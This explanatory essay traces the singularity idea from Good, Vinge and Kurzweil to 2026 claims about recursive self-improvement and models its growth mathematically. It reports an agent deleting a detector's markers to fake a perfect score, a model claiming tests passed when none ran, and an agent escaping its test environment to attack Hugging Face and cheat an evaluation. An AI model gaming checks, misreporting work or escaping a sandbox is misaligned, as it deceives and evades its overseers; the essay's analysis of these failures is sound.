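# The Singularity story: AI that improves itself, repairs itself and scales at almost no cost

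## What the Singularity story claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines do the work of improving machines, and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the idea, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026).

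In the common Singularity story, AI systems improve themselves without people, recover from their own faults and multiply at almost no extra cost, leading to runaway growth in their abilities. Loosely, a singularity is a point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer. In the mathematical sense, it is a finite date at which a modelled quantity would reach infinity. A forecast of a singularity can be right in the loose sense but wrong in the mathematical one.

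### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition: an ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Laid out premise by premise, the argument runs like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century.
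2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine therefore designs machines better than any person does, and can produce something better than the best that people managed, which is to say better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer again, and the process repeats. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
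5. The first such machine is thus the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third premise more or less follows from the definition and the second premise, but the fourth does not. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow and gave no further reason, yet a process of improvement can repeat forever and produce only a limited total gain. If the first redesign adds ten points of ability, the second adds five, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes twenty. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes an example from ordinary software. A program that rewrites code to run faster, applied to its own code, might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more.

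The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument Yampolskiy summarised, supplied the missing premise and named it the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. The gains would then compound. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as intelligent as the starting point and the fiftieth more than a hundred times. Whether the thesis is true of AI research is a factual question that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle.

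Good also made claims about cost, which later retellings tend to omit. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine that has no more mental potential than a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, but one to match the baby Newton would then take only a "further small percentage increase in cost". The engineers would school this machine, show it how it was built, and set it to work on a successor that was both larger and "far more economical". In the 1965 paper, going from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence doubles the cost. Good still expected the first machine to be enormously expensive, and machines to become cheap only afterwards.

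Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had ever happened in a science, not infinitely fast. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not, and guessed that the whole development would come in 1978. It had not come by then or by the end of the twentieth century. This suggests that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it does not count against his claim about what would follow if somebody built it.

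### Shorter cycles and accelerating returns

Good left the timing vague. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The cycle time, meaning the time from one AI system to its better successor, would therefore fall with each round of improvement. Vinge drew an analogy with the gap between animals and people. Animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection works, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would open a comparable gap between themselves and people.

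Vinge defined the singularity loosely, as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biology) and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

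He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, people would not manage to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, and growth in its performance would level off in the early 2000s. Machines would still be very powerful, but there would be no runaway growth in their intelligence.

Shorter cycles can lead to infinity, but shortening alone is not enough. Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last and the first takes a year to build.

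| Years taken by successive generations | How capability grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Exponentially, doubling every year | No |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | Roughly double-exponentially: the growth rate itself grows exponentially | No |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | As 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years | Yes, after two years |

If the first cycle takes a year and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, the cycles add up to two years, so infinitely many generations fit in before that date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built a well-known model of this kind. If the later cycles instead take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit and no such date exists. Vinge's premise fits either pattern. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so the assumptions of any model that predicts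 a singularity must break down before the predicted date.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that the history of technology follows the pattern in the middle of the table. His "law" rests on two feedback loops. People use the methods produced by one stage of technology to build the next, and they put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. As evidence, he plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. He expected that when one method reached its limit, as he thought shrinking transistors would by 2019, another would take over. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

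Kurzweil explicitly rejected the mathematical sense of "singularity". He wrote that growth will look like a rupture to people living through it, but that there is no mathematical discontinuity and growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In his account, the trend is already under way and doesn't depend on the arrival of a first ultraintelligent machine. People remain part of it by merging with their technology, around 2045 according to the later book.

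The price record is evidence of acceleration, but growing investment is part of the mechanism Kurzweil proposes, so the record cannot show what would happen if budgets stopped growing. The Singularity story depends on the stronger claim that the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

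### How engineers make and run an AI model

The 2025 and 2026 versions of the Singularity story are about a particular kind of machine that already exists, whereas Good, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about hypothetical ones. The recent versions are hard to understand without knowing how that kind of machine works.

A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters. The training program gives the model some text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Training a leading model takes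 many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

Inference means running the trained model to do work. The parameters normally stay fixed during inference, so use alone does not make a model more capable. When people speak of AI "improving itself", they usually mean that one model helps to build the next, and only rarely that a model changes its own parameters while it runs.

An agent is a model run in a loop by a program that gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is done or something stops it. An agent that edits training code, starts an experiment and reads the output is doing a piece of AI research.

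All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation available from chips. Training, experiments and inference draw on the same supply. A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by finding methods that need less of it. Capability, written C, is what a model can do, as scored by some stated measure. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, written A, which measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. A doubles when the compute needed halves, as when a test score that took 100 units last year takes 50 today. Most modern arguments for an explosion rely on raising A, because AI systems doing research could in principle raise it without waiting for new chip factories.

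### The story in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Altman told a calm version of the story in *The Gentle Singularity*, which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His reason is that researchers can use AI to do AI research faster. If they could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, he argues, the rate of progress would be very different. He distinguishes AI tools that help people find better methods from a system "completely autonomously updating its own code", but calls the tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

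Altman described two more loops. The money that AI earns pays for more infrastructure, and robots may one day build robots. Once people had made the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means, those robots could run the supply chain from mines to factories and build more chip plants and data centres. Altman still describes the whole development as "one smooth curve" without a rupture, in which each wonder becomes routine. This puts him close to Kurzweil and far from Vinge.

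Recursive self-improvement became the industry's standard term during 2026, but speakers use it to mean different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reserves it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, to mean AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. OpenAI could therefore report "early signs" of it in existing systems, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, without contradicting Anthropic on the facts. The broader meaning is more useful, as long as anyone who uses it also states how much of the work people still do.

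In August 2026, people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. The next month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that sets its own questions and needs less supervision.

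Some people made claims about the singularity that went further than these descriptions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills". The heads of the payments company Stripe wrote in a letter that it began on January 1, 2026, citing a change in long-run trends such as the rate at which people start companies. In *The silicon god delusion*, ftav quoted the letter with some scorn. This is the loosest use of the term. Kurzweil's singularity would be unmistakable, but Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that in Altman's gradual version, each new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. That makes it hard to say what observation would count against it.

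### Three claims in one story

The claim that AI systems improve themselves without people has the clearest history. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and Vinge repeated the idea with a shorter timescale. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that in the near future each version of Claude, the company's model, could come from the version before it "without human involvement". Altman's essay does not go as far as claiming that AI improves itself without people.

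Yampolskiy counted a system as recursively self-improving only if it got "better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not. He also distinguished direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes, from indirect self-improvement, where people and machines share the work. Everything the companies had announced by the autumn of 2026 was indirect.

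Hardly anyone states the claim that AI systems recover from their own faults. Fault recovery means detecting that something has gone wrong, finding the cause, repairing it and resuming work. Good came closest when he observed that redundancy lets the brain work well even though its neurons are unreliable. But tolerating broken parts is different from noticing and correcting a bad design. Altman's essay does not raise the subject. The word "autonomous" implies the claim, because if no people help build the successor, the AI itself has to notice a crashed training run, a corrupted dataset or an experiment that measured the wrong thing.

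Anthropic describes Claude tracking down a fault that was crashing training jobs, though an engineer had directed it to the problem. Today's models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic warns that such failures could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". Of the main proponents' texts, only Anthropic's directly addresses inherited faults, and it treats recovery as an open question.

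Critics have been more explicit than enthusiasts about what an autonomous AI would require. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that neither had happened. He said the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compared the problem with attempts to build a living cell from chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but they have not managed to get the processes that produce and maintain those components to work together without disabling one another.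 Klainerman sees the same gap between improving parts of an AI system under human direction and creating a process that keeps itself going. The analogy proves little, since engineers can inspect and edit software far more easily than a cell, but it does show that calling an AI "autonomous" assumes its processes can keep one another working.

The last claim is that the marginal cost of AI, meaning the cost of one more copy or one more hour of AI work, is almost zero. Yampolskiy listed instant copying among the advantages of software over human programmers. Altman extends the idea to hardware with his robots and data centres, and his essay also forecasts a price of intelligence tied to that of electricity. Anthropic makes a narrower claim, that carrying out research work now "costs almost nothing in human time", although it still uses compute. The qualification is important because a new copy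 of a model, though only a file, needs chips to run on.

Some of these claims could be true without the others. Copies could be cheap while people still directed every improvement, or a system might design excellent successors that were extremely expensive to run. The runaway growth in capability that the story describes requires six assumptions to hold.

- Returns to research do not fall too fast. These returns are the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort. If ideas get harder to find faster than better AI can add effort, the gains fade, as in the sequence ten, five, two and a half.
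- Cycles get shorter. If a training run takes three months however clever its designer, cycle time has a floor, and growth can be quick without accelerating.
- No other input runs short. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back the result however much of the others is added; chips, electricity and human review are all candidates.
- The system catches its own faults before they spoil the work or pass into its successors.
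- Running costs stay small, even as the models grow more capable and the tasks get longer.
- Capability behaves like one rising quantity. Good's definition assumes a machine that is better at everything, whereas Yampolskiy pointed out that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

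## Ways in which AI systems improve AI systems

Most systems called self-improving run some version of the same loop. A person or a program proposes a change, a test scores the result, the change is kept if the score rises, and the loop starts again from the new version. Anthropic runs a small example each time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites part of the code, checks that it still passes the same correctness tests, times it and tries again. Anthropic sets the goal and the tests in advance, so Claude contributes only the proposed changes.

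The loop is much older than language models. Earlier evolutionary programs made many of their changes at random, and nearly every random edit to a computer program breaks it. A language model's edits are far more likely to work. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 system, used millions of proposals from small models, whereas its successor AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from larger ones. They also found that AlphaEvolve does better as the model inside it improves. The loop could therefore become recursive if it produces a better model, because the next round would begin with better proposals.

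How much an AI system can improve itself or other AI systems depends on what it is allowed to change. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, improves only its own skill at a game. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent from 2025, edits its own tools and instructions. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms, including some used to train AI. At the leading companies, AI now does much of the research on the next model.

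| Form | What changes | What stays fixed | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The parameters of one network | The rules, the learning method and the network's design | The rules, the learning method and the chips |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code: its tools, instructions and working procedure | The language model and the way the search chooses which agents to build on | The first agent, the search procedure and the test tasks |
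| AlphaEvolve | An algorithm that somebody wants to improve | The language models, during a run, and the scoring program | The problem, a starting program and the scoring program |
| A company's AI research | Code, data, training methods and, through them, the next model | Nothing in principle; in practice, the goals and standards of success | The choice of problems, the judgement of results, chips and money |

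### Self-play within fixed rules

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no example games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. A search program uses those outputs to choose which continuations to simulate, and returns better move probabilities than the network's. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's and its predictions closer to the game's actual result. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games to learn from.

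For each position, training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the predicted one, while πₐ and pₐ are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move a. The rules of the game determine z, and nothing the network learns can alter them.

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, tested each new version against the best version so far and kept it only if it won more than 55 percent of their games. AlphaZero dropped these matches and continuously updated a single network, using only the results of its games to guide the updates.

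AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train its network. After four hours it played better chess than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. So a program can go from random moves to superhuman play without human examples. But skill at chess does not help anyone design a better learning method, and no player can do better than perfect play. Klainerman describes this as improvement within a fixed framework that people designed.

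### An agent that rewrites its own tools

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a rewrite is beneficial.

One system starts with a simple programming agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.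 This matters because some changes help only later. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The changes were ones a good engineer might make. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting it, but a descendant gained a command that replaces one exact passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

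Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the agents rewrote themselves. In one comparison, the original agent did all the rewriting, so the agents it produced got better at the tasks but the rewriter never did. Progress quickly tapered off. This is direct evidence, on a small scale, that the full system was improving its ability to make improvements. In another comparison, the system kept only the latest agent, and a single bad change held back every agent after it.

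Some of the gain was specific to the tasks used in the search. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but 30.7 percent on the full set. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores selects partly for luck. Much of the gain still carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, about twice the original agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the improved agent scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the original agent.

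The language model itself never changed. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because it would take too much computing. Even without it, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a successor from August 2026, gets more from each trial by comparing agents with one another. It reports a rise from 50.8 to 93.2 percent on 60 Polyglot tasks, compared with 77.9 percent for a rival method with the same limit of 200 evaluations. An agent that solves 93 percent of a test has little left to gain from it, so somebody has to supply harder tasks for the improvement to continue.

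### Searching for better algorithms

AlphaEvolve applies the loop to a program its user wants to improve. The user marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then takes a parent program and a few other past attempts from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. One of Google's Gemini models responds with edits. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the evaluator and stores the result. Smaller tests can come first, so that only promising candidates reach the larger ones, which may take 100 hours of computing each.

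Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Volker Strassen's 1969 method for that case.

AlphaEvolve's work on Google's own computing is closer to the Singularity story, because a model helped speed up the training of its own successors. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve also sped up a basic operation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent, and reduced the engineering work for such a task from weeks to days.

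Running 23 percent faster cuts an operation's time by about 19 percent. Since training became only 1 percent shorter, the operation AlphaEvolve sped up must have accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. Even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5 percent. The saving recurs with each training run, but it does not grow unless AlphaEvolve finds further savings elsewhere.

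Some cases of AI improving AI do not form a loop. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and so reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. The improved model helps geneticists but does not improve AlphaEvolve.

### AI in a company's own research

At the leading companies, the loop covers the whole process of building a model. One version of Claude writes code and runs experiments, and Anthropic uses the results to build the next version, which then takes over the work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI has published a similar account of how its researchers use coding agents. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took this as a sign that the practice had spread almost everywhere that year.

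AI systems can also do research that goes beyond writing code to order. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a compute cost of about $18,000.

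The agents put in perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, so the comparison is better evidence of what a group of agents can achieve than of their skill per hour. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which turned an open question into a score that the agents could raise.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

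Writers disagree about which of these cases count as recursive self-improvement. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which measures AI abilities, reviewed 28 works from Good to the summer of 2026. He found that most of their terms were coined once and never used again. Jack Clark of Anthropic uses two senses, a "maximalist" one in which an AI designs its successor by itself and a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60 percent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which is close to the maximalist sense.

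Three definitions cover most of the range of meanings given to "recursive self-improvement". In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for any case in which AI contributes to better AI, even if people still do almost all of the work and the gains soon taper off. Anthropic's definition requires full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues avoid the term because of the confusion and ask instead whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no growth in outside inputs.

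Consider one AI company in three possible situations.

| Situation | Any AI contribution | Full automation | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code, people choose the problems, and progress would slow without more chips every year | Yes | No | No |
| People still choose the problems, but progress keeps speeding up with the same staff and chips | Yes | No | Yes |
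| Nobody works there any more, but each improvement is harder to find than the last and progress slows | Yes | Yes | No |

The top row roughly describes where the companies stood in 2026. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI into AI research was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. The other rows show that automation and acceleration do not always occur together. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good treated automation as enough for acceleration.

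*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) applies a further test, which concerns the ability to improve. A case passes only if each system helps build a successor that needs less work for a similar further gain, or gets a bigger gain from the same resources, and if this continues from one successor to the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, because its improved agents did better than the fixed rewriter. For AlphaEvolve to pass, someone would have to show that a Gemini model trained 1 percent more efficiently then found the next saving more easily.

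Writers differ on what counts as the "self" in self-improvement. An online post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, separates an "easy" version, in which AI researchers build other AI systems, from a "hard" one, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. Everything at the companies belongs to the easy version. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes human researchers, laboratories, computing infrastructure, evaluation procedures and whole organisations. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio objects that what a system can do depends on where one draws its boundaries.

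If the "self" in self-improvement means a company with its staff and machines, the idea is much less strange. Firms have always used their products to make better products, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that almost any technology has such feedback loops. This broad definition is still the right one for predicting the speed of progress, because a loop that includes people can accelerate too. But the Singularity story requires both that the company speeds up and that its AI could improve without the company, and evidence of the first is not evidence of the second.

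### Gaming the test

A loop of this kind improves whatever its test measures. If the test is a poor measure of what people want, the loop will produce systems that score well without doing what people want.

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, which was to produce agents that would prevent their language model from making up tool use. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, and reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers had the software add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A detector then looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool. The researchers told the agents to leave the markers alone and hid the detector's code from them.

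Over 150 rounds, one agent earned 1.67 points out of 2 by legitimate means, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another earned the full 2 points after only two modifications by deleting the markers the detector relied on, while the model went on inventing tool results. The researchers report that such gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the detector's code, but hiding the code did not eliminate it.

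The loop makes such a failure worse because high-scoring agents in the archive are more likely to be chosen as parents. An agent with a false perfect score will therefore tend to have more descendants than one with a genuine score of 1.67. In this case people could see the trick by reading the code, but a system that improved itself without people would need another way to detect it.

### The need for an independent check

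Could a model do without an outside test altogether, and simply learn from its own output? The mathematician and computer scientist Hector Zenil and two co-authors argue that it could not. Their paper has a forbidding title, but the core of the argument is short. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, treat a model as a probability distribution Q over possible texts, and train a successor R to predict texts drawn from Q. The successor's average error is

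H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's texts are and does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the old model. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor under this objective is an exact copy. Training on the old model's output therefore rewards fidelity to that model and provides no signal for improving on it.

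In practice the copy is slightly worse, because training uses a limited number of samples. In the simplest case, each successor adopts the frequencies it saw in N samples. Each generation multiplies the chance that two random outputs differ by 1 − 1/N on average. With 100 samples per generation, about 37 percent of the original variety is left after 100 generations. Real training is far more complicated than counting frequencies, and Zenil and colleagues do not claim that every model trained on synthetic text must decay.

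Outside information can prevent the drift, even in shrinking amounts. If each generation mixes some outside data into its training, and the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the model's initial error eventually disappears. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of that error remains permanently. The outcome depends on the total amount of correction, regardless of whether a person provides it.

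Successful self-improving systems learn from outside checks on their output, not from imitation alone. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules of the game determined who won. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of the model's confidence in it. Code can be tested, and training runs can be timed. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and conclude that a self-improving system can run autonomously but not as a closed loop, because it must remain open to being proved wrong by something other than itself.

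Even good checks can reward the wrong result. A training program can run faster by training a worse model, so Anthropic checks correctness as well as speed. In August 2026 researchers used AlphaEvolve to work on the exponent of matrix multiplication, a number that describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searches for a lower upper bound on this exponent, and each candidate ran for about five hours on one chip. Because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its numbers, a search that rewards tiny gains could reward rounding errors. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) explains that a separate program therefore recalculated the final bound in exact fractions.

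Much of AI research lacks the certainty of mathematics. No program can measure whether a research question is worth asking or whether a surprising result means what it seems to mean. Zenil and colleagues consider evaluation the hardest problem. An intelligence explosion is supposed to widen a system's abilities and change its goals, so the evaluator would have to improve too, and something would then have to check the evaluator.

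An experiment that Salvaggio describes gives some idea of how agents perform without a ready-made score. In the summer of 2026, researchers took the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked agents to investigate them from scratch. The papers' authors graded the results, and they may have been hard to please because they were judging alternatives to their own work. The agents handled the engineering well but did badly at the research. They did not use feedback effectively, and they kept going with approaches that had plainly failed. In Anthropic's safety experiment, by contrast, agents did excellent work once people had given them a score to raise.

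Language models have made it easy to propose improvements, so there are more to test, and the tests become harder to write as the systems improve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists rising validation costs, diminishing returns and limited compute among the things that could keep gains over a few generations from becoming sustained acceleration.

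## When self-improvement speeds up and when it dies away

Whether a few gains turn into sustained acceleration depends on how much each gain adds to the speed of the next. Most mathematical models of self-improvement start from one short equation:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r measures how strongly past gains speed up further progress. If r is 0, past gains have no effect, and A grows by the same amount every year. If r is 1/2, doubling A makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to claiming that r is at least 1.

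In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes 12 months.

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4, 27.6 | 7.9 years | 30 years | 273 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9, 6.4, 5.2 | 3.4 years | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |

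If r is 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 64 months and the equation has a singularity in the mathematical sense. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. A still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, which writers on the subject call a "fizzle".

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give the general rule. If the rate of improvement is at least k × A^r and r is above 1, A becomes infinite no later than

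A₀^(1 − r) / (k × (r − 1))

where A₀ is the starting value. In the example A₀ is 1 and k is about 0.052 per month, which gives the same 64 months. If r is 1 or less and k stays bounded, no such date exists.

The three cases look alike early on. The first two doublings take 22 months in the fastest case and 27 in the slowest, and a modest error in measuring A could hide that difference.

### Crowding and harder ideas

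The exponent r combines several effects. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones separated them in an equation for how research produces new technology, and most recent models of AI research build on it:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) represents crowding. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate the rest, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

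Ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and the exponent β (beta) measures how strong this effect is. If β is 0.3, the growth rate that a given group of researchers can achieve falls by 19 percent with each doubling of A. If β is 0.9, it falls by 46 percent.

With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so any positive β puts r below 1 and progress slows. Jones argued that technology had still grown exponentially because the number of researchers had too. On such a path, λ times the growth rate of the number of researchers equals β times the growth rate of A. The returns to research, meaning the percentage gain in A for each 1% increase in research effort, are therefore λ/β.

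### When AI does the research

If AI systems do the research, a gain in efficiency also adds researchers. A company whose models need half as much compute can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Suppose that AI does all the research, and write H for the compute devoted to it. Measured in suitable units, research labour is then

L = H × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × (H × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × H^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

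If H stays fixed, δ × H^λ is a constant and can be written k. The result is the equation at the start of this section, with

r = 1 + λ − β

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r, are above 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 1.3. When A doubles, so does the AI workforce, which alone would make progress 1.52 times as fast. The greater difficulty of finding new ideas reduces that speed by 19 percent, so progress ends up 1.23 times as fast and the next doubling takes 0.81 times as long. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.7, the reduction is 46 percent, and progress slows to 0.81 times its earlier speed.

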